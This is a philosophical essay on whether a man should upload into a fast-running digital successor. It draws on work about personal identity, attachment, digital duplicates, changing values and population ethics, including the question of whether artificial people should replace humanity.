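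Cohen's bias toward existing things also covers things that are going to exist, because he thinks we can owe them respect too. Bader infers that if one thing will replace another whatever we do, the bias applies equally to both and we have nothing to regret. He argues that the same should hold if a replacement is certain and we can choose only which one it will be. Dave is in that position, because his character at 40 will be gone by the time he is 80 whether he stays human or uploads, and he can choose only what replaces it. So Cohen's argument gives Dave no reason to prefer the human future for the sake of his present character. At most it might give him a reason to change slowly, but Bader finds it unclear whether Cohen would ask us to delay an inevitable loss.

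Nebel proposes a different kind of conservatism. Some things, especially people, are worth caring about for their own sakes, so we have reason to want their lives to go well. We should preserve them when, and because, this is good for them. If a destructive scan kills Dave, he loses 40 good years, and DigiDave's centuries can't make up for his loss. But if Dave survives the scan, he hasn't lost his life.

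Nebel thinks caring about a child is a reason to let her grow up, since growing up is normally good for her. He compares some valuable things to conversations. It may be bad to cut a conversation short, but nobody has reason to prolong it past its proper end. Childhood seems to be like that. A 40-year-old man's character has no such natural end, but outgrowing it may still be good for him.

A change to a digital person might also be reversible. Suppose the clinic kept a file of DigiDave from the day he woke. After 400 subjective years he has almost nothing in common with that man, and the clinic offers to erase him and run the old file. Nebel discusses a similar choice about All Souls, an Oxford college and one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving. He imagines that it has just become, among other things, a Christian rock record label, and that we could undo the change.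 Any conservative would want to undo it, but Cohen's principle protects whatever exists now, including the record label. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his principle favours a new thing over restoring an old one, and saw this as a shortcoming.

Quigley's solution is to base conservatism on attachment. We become attached to the things that make up our lives, and losing them hurts. The attachment continues after the thing is gone, but fades over time. If a faulty update changed DigiDave's character this morning, his friends could reasonably want the old version back by tonight. But after 400 years, DigiDave has other friends and a life he wants to continue. His old friends might still miss the earlier version, but erasing DigiDave to restore it would look very much like killing someone.

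Quigley also defends the attachments themselves, using Cohen's idea that we should accept some things as given. Cohen thought that a wish for mastery over everything was repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Quigley makes the milder claim that someone who always looks for improvements may be less happy than someone who is content, even if most of the improvements succeed. The advice to be content would be good for DigiDave if engineers ever learned to edit characters, because he might otherwise spend centuries adjusting himself and never enjoy the result. But he could follow it and still change a great deal.

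### Loving one person in particular

Cohen's view is easiest to accept when it concerns someone we love. Quigley remarks that people should love their spouses as they are, and not be ready to leave for a similar partner with slightly better features. A wife who was ready to leave Dave for such a partner would hardly love him at all. In Plato's *Symposium*, Diotima instead teaches that one person's beauty is the same as another's, so we should love beauty itself and not the people who have it. If she were right, a woman who loved Dave for his wit and kindness ought to be pleased to exchange him for someone with more of both.

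Even if love merely distorts our preferences in a way that happens to be good for us, Dave's widow wouldn't be wrong about what she had lost. A better match might make her happy, as a second marriage might, but she would still have lost her first husband.

On the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view, as Nebel describes it, to value something in the full sense is to be attached to it, and we can be attached only to what we know. DigiDave doesn't exist on the evening before the scan, so Dave's wife can't love him yet, however lovable he will be, and his being a better match can't count for her in advance. Attachment explains a good deal about marriage, but Nebel objects that it can't explain everything we have reason to value, because we have reason to protect a distant wilderness that nobody has ever seen.

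Whether she has lost Dave, however, depends on who DigiDave is, and we can't settle that by appealing to love. If the scan destroys Dave's brain and DigiDave is Dave, she still has her husband but can no longer touch him as she did. Parfit thought teletransportation was about as good as ordinary survival. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explain that he said "about" because we may be sentimental about our old bodies, which they think matters no more than being sentimental about old shoes. Parfit later dropped the word. But the body may matter more than old shoes to a woman who has slept beside it for 15 years. Using Cohen's idea of personal value, she can say that she has lost something even if Dave has survived.

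If DigiDave is someone else, Dave's wife is a widow, and DigiDave sincerely remembers their wedding as he tries to comfort her. Karpus and Strasser mention an episode of *Black Mirror* in which Martha's boyfriend Ash dies in an accident. A company builds her a chatbot from his messages, and later a robot that looks and moves like him. Martha knows it isn't Ash but struggles with how closely it resembles him. Dave's wife would find DigiDave harder to refuse, because he would have feelings that she could hurt. She might not be able to mourn properly either, since many of her friends would deny that anyone had died.

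If the scan spares Dave's brain, she keeps BioDave, though the two men's competing claims may cause trouble. She loses him when he dies at 80, as she would have without the scan. DigiDave shares many of her early memories and could be a great comfort, but he has lived apart from her for 400 years and is not the man she grew old with, even if he is a better man than BioDave.

It is less clear what she loses if Dave survives uploading and then changes beyond recognition. The argument from love seems to count against her. If she loves Dave and not just his qualities, she should go on loving him when they change. Someone who says that no better match could replace Dave can't easily also say that he is gone once he stops being funny.

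But a marriage also needs someone who remembers enough of the couple's life together and still wants to be there. If DigiDave has lost both the memories and the wish to stay, his wife has lost her marriage even though her husband is alive. Families of people with severe dementia experience a similar loss, though her husband is thriving. His friends can lose him sooner, because a friendship that consists of playing music together on Thursdays ends when one of the players can no longer bear the music, even if he remembers every evening and wishes the others well.

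### Is a person worth more for being rare?

Another worry is that a copy makes the original less valuable by making him less scarce. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm note that ethicists commonly think scarcity adds to the value of a life. They see a plausible initial case that duplicates threaten this value.

They are writing about AI systems that imitate a particular person, such as a chatbot trained on someone's writing, which are much less than a copied mind. Karpus and Strasser describe a chatbot that researchers made from the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent, using the language model GPT-3. Even experts found it difficult to tell the chatbot's answers from Dennett's, and people without training in philosophy did no better than chance. The researchers had promised him that it would not outlive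 him, and they deleted it when he died. Deleting it was different from deleting DigiDave, because nobody had much reason to think that the chatbot felt anything.

Danaher and Nyholm distinguish two kinds of scarcity. You are instrumentally scarce because you can serve only a few purposes at once, and for a limited time. You are intrinsically scarce because your identity and experiences are yours alone. A conjoined twin might see and hear nearly everything you do, but could not replace you if you died. A chatbot that answers your students while you sleep can make you less scarce instrumentally, but not intrinsically.

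Lundgren replies in *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) that the thesis has no support. It is certainly hard to believe if it concerns the value people have for their own sakes. Identical twins aren't worth less than other people, and a plague doesn't make the survivors' lives more precious. Answering his critics in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), Nyholm describes the question as how duplicates might be seen to affect our value, both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. The fear is more reasonable when it concerns resources, since a plague may raise survivors' wages and BioDave could lose work to his copy.

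Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, add a third kind, relational scarcity, which is the limit on how many meaningful relationships a person can keep up and on how deep and good they can be. Duplicates can ease the limit on numbers. A lonely grandparent abroad might enjoy talking to your duplicate between your calls, and you would have more time for the people closest to you. But duplicates can't directly make a relationship deeper. If you send your duplicate to meet your close friend Eve, you don't experience the meeting, the duplicate experiences nothing, and Eve is chatting with an imitation. Voinea and colleagues propose that a relationship has value in itself only if both partners experience it, which usually leaves them with shared memories.

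DigiDave passes part of this test, because we are assuming that he is conscious. He and Eve could have a real friendship from the day he wakes, provided he slowed down to her pace, and she could have the full attention of two people who care about her. But as with the chatbot, BioDave wouldn't experience any of that friendship. If DigiDave is not Dave, he also wasn't there for the years of friendship he remembers, and Eve might reasonably feel that she was starting a new friendship with someone who already knew her secrets.

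### What a duplicate could do without being you

People want to live longer partly for the sake of things that someone else could do. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension: What Matters?* (Iglesias and colleagues, *American Journal of Bioethics*, 2024) discusses "digital doppelgängers", AI systems that reproduce a person's traits or carry on a person's projects after death. It claims that such a system could plausibly fulfil, at least in part, some of the aims of a longer life, including relational aims and leaving a legacy. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski quote this claim in *I Contain Multitudes*, a commentary for the same journal.

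Voinea and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that paper, argue that a doppelgänger can fulfil a dead person's aim only if the person doesn't have to experience the result. It can't enable a dead parent to hear a child's piano recital, but it might finish the long letter of advice that the parent meant the child to read at 18.

The same division applies to DigiDave if he isn't Dave. He can go to Dave's daughter's recital and enjoy it, but Dave still misses it. Dave could be fairly satisfied with such a successor if he wanted another 400 years mostly so that someone would finish his proof and look after his family, but not if he mainly wanted to see what happened next.

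D'Alessandro and colleagues argue that one doppelgänger won't suit every purpose. A family might want a homely one that remembers private moments, while a museum would want one that kept to the dead person's public life. Historians might want an archive they could question, and an unfinished project would need a surrogate with the right skills and commitments but few intimate memories. Several might run at once. Iglesias and colleagues suggest we may have reason for self-interested concern about beings whose behaviour and goals match our own. If so, D'Alessandro and colleagues ask, which of these "personlike fragments" is most us?

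DigiDave isn't a fragment, so that question doesn't apply to him. But according to the commentary, some purposes call for a doppelgänger that can learn and change, while others need one that permanently keeps the original personality. A young widow might want her husband's doppelgänger to grow older with her, whereas a founder might want his to defend the same principles forever. DigiDave can't do both, and if he changes quickly, he will be unreliable at preserving Dave's personality. A chatbot programmed to deliver Dave's letter on his daughter's eighteenth birthday would do so, but DigiDave might have forgotten by then why it mattered.

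So an unconscious system that never outgrows Dave could serve some of his aims better than a conscious successor would. That is a good reason to leave the letter with a chatbot, but not to stop DigiDave from changing. If Dave had DigiDave made only to carry on Dave's work, and wanted him kept unchanged for that purpose, Dave would be treating him merely as a means to carry out his plans.

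## Whose values should judge the change?

If Dave lets DigiDave change, DigiDave may come to judge Dave's life by values that Dave never had. Suppose Dave repairs wooden boats in the town where he grew up. At 40 he cares about his family, his craft and whether the harbour will last. Twenty calendar years after the scan, DigiDave has experienced 200 years. He remembers the harbour fondly, as people remember their first school, but it now seems small to him, and so does his old pride in a well-fitted plank. DigiDave is glad he changed, but Dave would have been appalled if he had seen it coming.

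Both men can be sincere, and both can know the relevant facts. Adding up welfare won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what makes a life worth having. Someone who believes there is one correct set of values can say that at least one of the men is mistaken, but still has to work out which. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) finds that belief implausibly strong. He starts from the ordinary problem of how to decide when your values may change before you live with the results. He had spent more than a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that as a parent he might no longer mind losing the things he would have to give up.

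### The Russian's promise

The best-known case for siding with the earlier self is Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist, which Tobia borrowed for his experiments. In the full version, set in the nineteenth century, the socialist has yet to inherit his land when he signs a document that will automatically give it to the peasants. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband "only as his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

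Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can cancel it. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise while he is begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. It makes no difference that he told his wife in advance to ignore him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can believe she is still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Her promise is then like one made to a friend who has since died, to help his children.

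Parfit quotes a novel in which Nadya, who has waited fourteen years for her husband, realises that a stranger with his name will walk through the door. Dave's wife might see DigiDave the same way.

Many readers sympathise with the Russian's wife, but that may be because they prefer the young man's ideals, not because those ideals came first. In Tobia's reversed version, where the man grows more generous with age, hardly anyone would want his wife to hold him to his earlier views. If coming first gave a self authority, both young men would have it. So the case supports Dave only if his attachment to his family and his harbour is better than whatever DigiDave now cares about, which is what they disagree about.

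### Could Dave bind DigiDave?

Dave could do what the Russian did. On the morning of the scan, he could ask the clinic to lock DigiDave's devotion to the harbour in place and give his wife the only key, after making her promise never to use it. Twenty years later, DigiDave might tell her that he still longs for the harbour, wishes he didn't, and wants the key.

If DigiDave is the same self as Dave, he can release her from the promise. If he is a different self, he can't, but then Dave has locked somebody else's mind. Parfit points out that you can promise to help a friend and all of your friend's later selves. But if you promise that all your own later selves will help, someone could object that you can't commit them, just as you can't commit your neighbour. Parfit also thinks it plausible that a commitment weakens as the person who made it changes. BioDave couldn't hold the key on Dave's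 behalf either, because by 60 he will have changed too.

The Russian partly avoids this difficulty because he binds his wife and gives away some land, but leaves his later self free to think what he likes. Pettigrew describes a similar case without a promise, in which Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension payments to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. Dave could put some of his savings in a trust for the harbour before the scan. As long as DigiDave could still pay for the computer he runs on, he would have little more reason to complain than a son whose father had left something to charity.

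Locking DigiDave's character is much harder to defend. Parents inevitably shape their children's values without asking, but few people would let them fix a child's values for life. Dave would be fixing the values of someone who will live ten times as long as Dave has.

### Choosing a life he can't imagine

Dave might try to choose the future he expects to value most. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices make this impossible. Some experiences teach you what something is like in a way nothing else could, as when a person sees colour for the first time. Some also change what you care about most. Having a child can do both, and so would becoming a vampire, Paul's best-known example. Friends who have become vampires may all tell you that they love it and that you can't understand until you join them, but they are judging it by the values they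 have as vampires.

Under the standard theory of rational choice, Dave should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul objects that Dave can't assign a value to DigiDave's life, because he doesn't know what it is like to be DigiDave or what he would want by then.

One reply, which Pettigrew calls fine-graining, is to treat this ignorance like any other. Dave may think there is a 70% chance that he would rate the new life at 10 and a 30% chance that he would rate it at 1, for an expected value of 7.3. If other people have already uploaded, he could base these probabilities on their reports. Paul answers that such a choice would be inauthentic, because Dave would be letting facts about other people replace his own view of his future. Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion by arguing instead that such evidence may not give Dave the knowledge he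 needs to act on it. Their worry is reasonable, since Dave may be unlike the others. Still, a patient doesn't seem inauthentic for asking, before agreeing to an operation, how many people regretted it, and Dave would be reckless not to ask.

A difficulty in Pettigrew's own theory makes Paul's objection harder to dismiss. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he treats adopting her as a single outcome, it has a value of 2, and not adopting has a value of 1. But if he separates the futures in which she is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, and supposes that his preferences will shift as he gets to know her, the value of adopting falls to 0. So the right choice depends on how much detail he uses to describe the future. Pettigrew's solution is to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. That would be hard for a parent,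 and if Paul is right, it's impossible for Dave, because he can't know what DigiDave will care about.

Paul suggests that people in this position can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This may suit a curious man, but Dave also has his daughter to consider. He knows she would be left waiting for him to phone, even if he doesn't know how it would feel to stop caring about her.

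### Why DigiDave's gladness doesn't settle it

DigiDave can reply that he has made the discovery and is delighted with it. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines what such gladness can prove. Harman is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use the same argument to conclude that she should have a baby now. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though she would love the child and reasonably be glad she had it.

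The argument seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will be no worse placed to judge it then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because they are judged by the truth, which stays the same. You can therefore defer to a future self who is at least as well informed as you are now. Harman argues that reasonable preferences have no such fixed standard, because they also depend on whom we love and who we have become. The girl's later preference would rest on her love for a particular child, whom she doesn't love yet.

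Harman applies the same reasoning to people who are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. Like McMahan's woman with a condition since birth, they can reasonably prefer the life they have had, but Harman denies that this shows what parents should choose for a baby now. Pettigrew disagrees with her analysis of the disability debate, though he agrees that later gladness can't settle such a choice.

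Harman's example closest to Dave's is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value the change. Harman denies that this is a good reason to enlist. Expecting to be glad later is normally some evidence that a choice is right, but she thinks it isn't if you would be glad only because you could no longer identify with the person you would otherwise have been. This may well be true of DigiDave, who after 200 years can hardly imagine being happy in a boatyard.

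Showing that he is much gladder than the man who stayed human wouldn't help DigiDave's case. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. Yet if she had the child, she would be intensely glad, as its mother, and only mildly glad if she didn't. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so how glad she would be is a poor guide to what she should choose.

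None of this shows that DigiDave was wrong to change. Harman thinks working on her paper really was better, and that her gladness was a sign of it. DigiDave's gladness could be such a sign too, if there are independent reasons to think his life is better. We should also be careful about relying on Dave's horror, which comes partly from his attachment to the man he already is.

### Giving each self a weight

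Dave could give DigiDave's attitudes some authority without giving them the last word. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with Parfit that our future reasons sometimes have authority when we deliberate now. Pettigrew offers a way to decide how much. He treats a person as a corporate entity made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive, deciding on behalf of them all. For each possible life, we ask how highly each self in that life would value it, and take a weighted average:

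*V* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + α*ₙuₙ*,

where each *u* is one self's rating of the life, each α is the weight of that self, and the weights add up to 1. If the present self isn't sure which life will result, it averages again, using its own present estimates of the probabilities.

On this method, it doesn't matter whether DigiDave prefers his life to the one he gave up. Pettigrew illustrates this with two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and you get the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate whichever pill you take, but you should take the first because you will love what you get. Pettigrew therefore goes further than Harman and holds that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken, even about an evening's work. It compares two lives by the standards of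 one later self, when we should compare how well each life would satisfy the selves who live it.

Suppose the clinic offers Dave two settings. On the steady setting, DigiDave keeps Dave's values for all 400 years, and every self rates that life at 6. On the open setting, his values change after a century. Dave and the early DigiDave rate the open life at 2, and the later DigiDave rates it at 10. (These ratings measure how much a self values a life, and are not the units of welfare used earlier.) If we ignore the years before the scan and give the later DigiDave a total weight of α, the value of the open life is

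2(1 − α) + 10α = 2 + 8α.

This is more than 6 when α is more than one half.

| How Dave sets the weights | Weight of the later DigiDave | Open life | Steady life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 75% | 8 | 6 |
| Early and late selves count equally | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| A year's weight halves every 50 years | about 25% | about 4 | 6 |

So Dave should choose the open setting if every year counts equally, and the steady one if the weights shrink as his connections to DigiDave weaken. Under equal weights, the result also depends on how fast DigiDave runs. If he ran a hundred times as fast as a human, the later self would have 97.5% of the weight, and Dave's objections would hardly count. This is strange, because a faster computer doesn't give Dave any better reason to change.

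Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, partly because he worries they would make it too easy to abandon your values. For example, someone might be able either to improve an oppressive society or to learn to approve of it as it is. Equal weights would favour learning to approve if that produced enough satisfaction, which he finds intolerable. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are far from your present ones. The weights may also depend on shared memories and beliefs, and on whether one self has made sacrifices for another.

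This only partly protects Dave. If the later DigiDave rated the open life at 102 instead of 10, he would need only 4% of the weight to tip the decision. Pettigrew expects a self with such extreme values to receive less weight, and hopes this will offset the higher rating, but it will do so only if the weight falls fast enough. The method also needs a common scale for Dave's ratings and DigiDave's, and some philosophers doubt that such a scale exists even within one life.

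Pettigrew's advice is more useful to a person making a choice than to someone judging a dispute. Dave decides on behalf of all his selves and gives DigiDave's values little weight because they are distant. Two hundred years later DigiDave is the one deciding, and he gives Dave's values little weight for the same reason. Both can follow the advice perfectly and still disagree about whether the change was good.

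### Tests for a good change

Perhaps we should ask how DigiDave changed, instead of which self is right. The simplest test is whether he approved. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed something like this for "nudges", which governments use to steer citizens' choices. They said a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) reports a worry Paul and Sunstein later raised, that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it has changed them. To avoid this, we could require DigiDave to endorse each change before he makes it.

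A person's advance endorsement of a change means little if someone else has arranged what they want, so we should also rule out manipulation. A company that made DigiDave easier to please because contented customers cost less would fail this test, even if he thanked it. But people's values can also drift without manipulation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy.

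Another test is whether the earlier self could recognise a reason for the change, even one that didn't persuade him. This would rule out a pill that made DigiDave devote himself to counting grains of sand, since he would see a point in counting them only after taking the pill. The test is far easier to pass if the earlier self is DigiDave just before the change rather than Dave, and we must still decide which of them it is.

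If DigiDave's changes were reversible, he could undo one that turned out badly. That would protect him well against mistakes he can notice, but poorly against a change that removes his wish to go back.

### A path with no wrong turning

The following life passes all these tests at every step. DigiDave begins by studying how water flows around a hull, because he wants to build better boats. After 30 years he finds the mathematics more interesting than the boats and closes his virtual workshop. He phones home every week, slowing down for the call. But a calendar week lasts ten weeks for him, and between calls he misses his family so badly that he can't work. In year 70 he asks an engineer to dull the ache, which his wife agrees does nobody any good. He finds that one call a month is enough, and later one a year. His closest friends are now mathematicians who run at his speed. In year 200 his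 daughter, who is 28, writes that the harbour is closing. He sends some money and a kind letter, and thinks no more about it.

DigiDave endorsed every change beforehand, each time for a reason he could already recognise, and nobody tricked him. For ten years after each change, the clinic offered to undo it, and he never wanted that. Even so, Dave would have recoiled from the man who wrote that letter.

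Someone who sides with Dave will say that these tests compare each DigiDave only with the one just before him. Even if each version would approve of becoming the next, the first might not approve of becoming the last, and the approved changes could add up to anything. DigiDave could check for this by rereading a letter from Dave every 50 years. That would be sensible, and it might have stopped him from cutting down the calls. But forbidding any change that Dave would reject would give Dave a veto.

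Someone who sides with DigiDave will ask which step was wrong. Dave acquired his own values gradually. At ten he may have badly wanted to leave town and been horrified at the thought of becoming a boat repairer. If that doesn't count against the adult Dave, it is hard to see why Dave's horror should count against DigiDave. Dave can reply that a child has few settled convictions, but DigiDave has had another 200 years to settle his.

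### Insight and mere change

Dave can defer to DigiDave about what he has learned without deferring to him about what to care about. Suppose Dave always opposed a new marina because he thought it would put his friends out of work, and DigiDave discovers that it would have saved their jobs. Harman's principle for beliefs applies here, so if Dave learned in advance that his better-informed future self would believe this, he should believe it too. But DigiDave stopped missing his daughter because he had an engineer make that change, not because he discovered anything, so Dave has no reason to defer to him about it.

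One way to tell the two apart, though it is too strict, is to imagine DigiDave writing to Dave. Anything that would persuade Dave as he is now is probably insight, but some insights can't be taught by letter. Someone who learns to hear the separate voices in a fugue, for example, hears something that was always there, but no letter could have taught them to hear it. If DigiDave's years of study have given him abilities like that, Dave can't dismiss them just because he doesn't understand them.

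DigiDave may also claim to be the better judge because he has lived both lives. But after 200 years he may have kept only about a sixteenth of what he shared with Dave. His old love of the harbour may be just a fact to him now, like his grandfather's birthplace. His judgement would deserve more trust if he could still feel why the harbour mattered and thought his new work mattered more.

That is a reason to look again at year 70. Dulling the ache took away DigiDave's way of noticing what he was giving up, whereas studying the flow of water gave him something new to understand. Dulling the ache wasn't necessarily a mistake. Grief fades too, and we don't think a widow has lost her judgement when she begins to sleep again. But when DigiDave later decided that one call a year was enough, he could no longer feel what the calls were for, so his approval is much weaker evidence for that decision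 than for his study of boats.

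## Is the digital person's flourishing good whoever it belongs to?

Suppose DigiDave's life is as good as he thinks it is, and 600 units is a fair measure of it. A stranger might be glad that somebody will spend 400 years with good friends and work he loves, without caring whether that person is Dave or what he owes to BioDave.

The total view is a theory that supports this gladness. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare across everyone who ever lives. If Dave stays away from the clinic, the world gets his remaining 40 units of welfare. A non-destructive scan gives it 640, and a destructive one 600. Theories of identity don't affect these figures, because the sum is the same whoever the units belong to. BioDave's disappointment and envy count, but they reduce the 640 by only about 5 units.

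Many people already reason this way about human extinction. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent observes that many of us think it would be far worse than the death of 99% of all people, and that the number of future lives lost is a good argument for this view. He also mentions two well-known objections to this way of counting. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happy one. Robert Nozick's utility monster gets so much out of every resource that, on this view, everyone else ought to be sacrificed to it.

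DigiDave is himself a small utility monster, since he gets 15 units out of a calendar year and BioDave gets 1. If the town had only enough electricity to run either DigiDave's computer or BioDave's dialysis machine, and neither man could wait, the total view would favour the computer by 15 to 1. Someone can accept that calculation and still think it would be wrong to unplug BioDave, because a theory of which outcomes are better needn't be a complete theory of how to treat people.

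### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humanity should make way for beings who would live better lives. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every trait that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could leave out the faults we inherited. Evolution shaped us for survival rather than happiness, so we grow old, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

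Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even though our choice also affects which people will be born. He then defends a counterpart, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. If we could make future generations far better off by a comparatively small sacrifice, we should make it, even if different people will exist as a result. When our choice determines who will exist, we can't raise or lower the welfare of any particular future person. We can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, so Shiller sees little difference between a duty to avoid the worse and a duty to choose the better. He adds that most large policies have some bad effects in the far future, so if only those effects counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

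Humans and artificial people would need some of the same land, energy and raw materials. Shiller concludes that once artificial people could use these resources to live much better lives than ours, we should arrange for our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could instead be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but not that anyone who went on having human children would be acting wrongly.

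Shiller partly agrees with the view that our imperfections give human lives their depth, but he thinks it very unlikely that we have just the right amount of misery, and says designers could give artificial people whatever limits were good for them. He also expects that creating artificial people would be easier than perfecting human bodies. If we value variety, he suggests that artificial people could be more varied than we are, and that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the species.

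Shiller's argument supports a scan that leaves BioDave his 40 years better than one that kills him, because the argument requires that people now alive lose little. It gives no particular reason to copy Dave. DigiDave wakes up with Dave's temper and prejudices, which Shiller hopes to leave out, so the clinic might do better to design a new person. If it does copy Dave, someone who agrees with Shiller should hope the copy outgrows him quickly.

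Anyone who shares Cohen's bias towards existing things will resist this. Shiller distrusts such attachments, because people have also been attached to their own sex or race at the expense of others. He accepts that sceptics may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could say, for example, that we owe future generations very little, which he considers extreme. A less extreme position is that we owe a good deal to whoever will exist, but have no duty to make sure that anyone does.

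### Making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, asked whether utilitarians must have as many happy children as possible. He thought not, because he took the classical utilitarians to mean that if someone exists, they should be as happy as possible. He imagined the king of a country called Fervia announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king plans to annex a city of extremely happy Martians, which will raise the average without making any Fervian happier. Narveson thought the king had tricked his subjects.

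He finds the same trick in the claim that we increase happiness by having a happy child. The child isn't happier than before, because it didn't exist before. Decades later, after he had given up utilitarianism, Narveson still held that parents don't confer life on anyone, because until they have a child there is no one to confer it on. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer quotes Narveson's best-known summary, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

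This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. If DigiDave is a new person, he wouldn't have been worse off had his computer never been started, because he wouldn't have existed. Narveson would allow the stranger to be glad about DigiDave, but only as a matter of taste. He said the same of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's preference for a universe of two million happy beings over one of a million equally happy ones. Narveson argued that we have to keep our promises but needn't make as many as we can, and that in the same way we needn't create people so that we can fulfil duties to them.

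Narveson could, however, count benefits to people who already exist in favour of the scan. DigiDave might finish Dave's proof or help look after his daughter. Danaher also argues, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

His view also gives more weight to DigiDave's happiness than the slogan suggests. Once DigiDave wakes, his happiness counts like anyone else's. Suppose he wakes on a computer that runs at human speed, and a year later the clinic offers to make it ten times faster. The upgrade would give him 585 units over the remaining 39 calendar years instead of 58.5, and the gain would go to someone who already exists. So a person who thinks creating DigiDave did him no good can still think outgrowing BioDave does him a great deal of good.

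Narveson is not neutral about misery. He argues that a duty to relieve suffering can only be broken if someone suffers, so a couple who knowingly have a miserable child break it, but a couple who decline to have a happy child break no duty. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends this view, known as the Procreation Asymmetry. It fits what many people believe about having children, but it is awkward when nobody knows how a life will turn out. Suppose there is a 99% chance that DigiDave will have his 600 units and a 1% chance that a fault will make his 400 years dreadful, at −600. If the misery counts against starting him and the happiness doesn't count in favour, the clinic should leave the computer off unless other people would benefit enough. The same reasoning would count against nearly every pregnancy. Narveson was discussing children whose misery their parents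 could predict, and he could say that small risks don't matter, but a small risk of 400 dreadful years surely matters somewhat.

Defenders of the person-affecting view also need to say whose interests count. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a circle that results if the interests of future people count but those of merely possible people don't. Suppose DigiDave would be miserable. Until the clinic decides to create him, he is only possible, so his interests don't count and it may go ahead. Once it decides to create him, he is a future person whose interests count, so it should stop. If it changes its mind, he is merely possible again and it may go ahead. Narveson avoids the circle because he asks only whether someone would end up suffering when the clinic could have prevented it.

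### Better for nobody in particular

The idea that whatever is bad must be bad for someone faces a harder problem. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited, yet her decision wasn't worse for the boy, since he would otherwise never have existed. Parfit raises the same problem about a community that uses up its resources. Centuries later, the quality of life is much lower than it might have been, but the policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so none of the people then alive would have existed without it.

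The clinic could face a similar choice. Today it has only a cheap computer, on which a copy of Dave would get a tenth of a unit a year, or 40 units in 400 years. In six months it will have a good one. By then Dave will have changed a little, and if uploading always creates a new person, the later scan will create a different person than a scan today would. A copy who woke on the cheap computer couldn't complain that the clinic should have waited, because then he would never have existed. It still seems the clinic should wait.

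Parfit's principle for such cases, Q, is that if the same number of people would ever live in either outcome, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q is hard to deny, and it means that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. So at least some goods are impersonal, and Narveson can't dismiss the stranger's gladness merely by asking whom DigiDave's existence benefits.

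But Q doesn't imply that we should make DigiDave. It compares only outcomes with equal numbers of people, and if DigiDave is a new person, making him adds one. Parfit points out that several principles imply Q but conflict when the numbers differ. One could hold that whoever comes to exist should be as well off as possible, and that nobody need come to exist. The clinic would then have to wait for the good computer if it was going to make a copy, but it could also make none. A principle of this kind is enough for Shiller, who assumes there will be a next generation and asks what it should be like, but it isn't enough to show that adding DigiDave is good.

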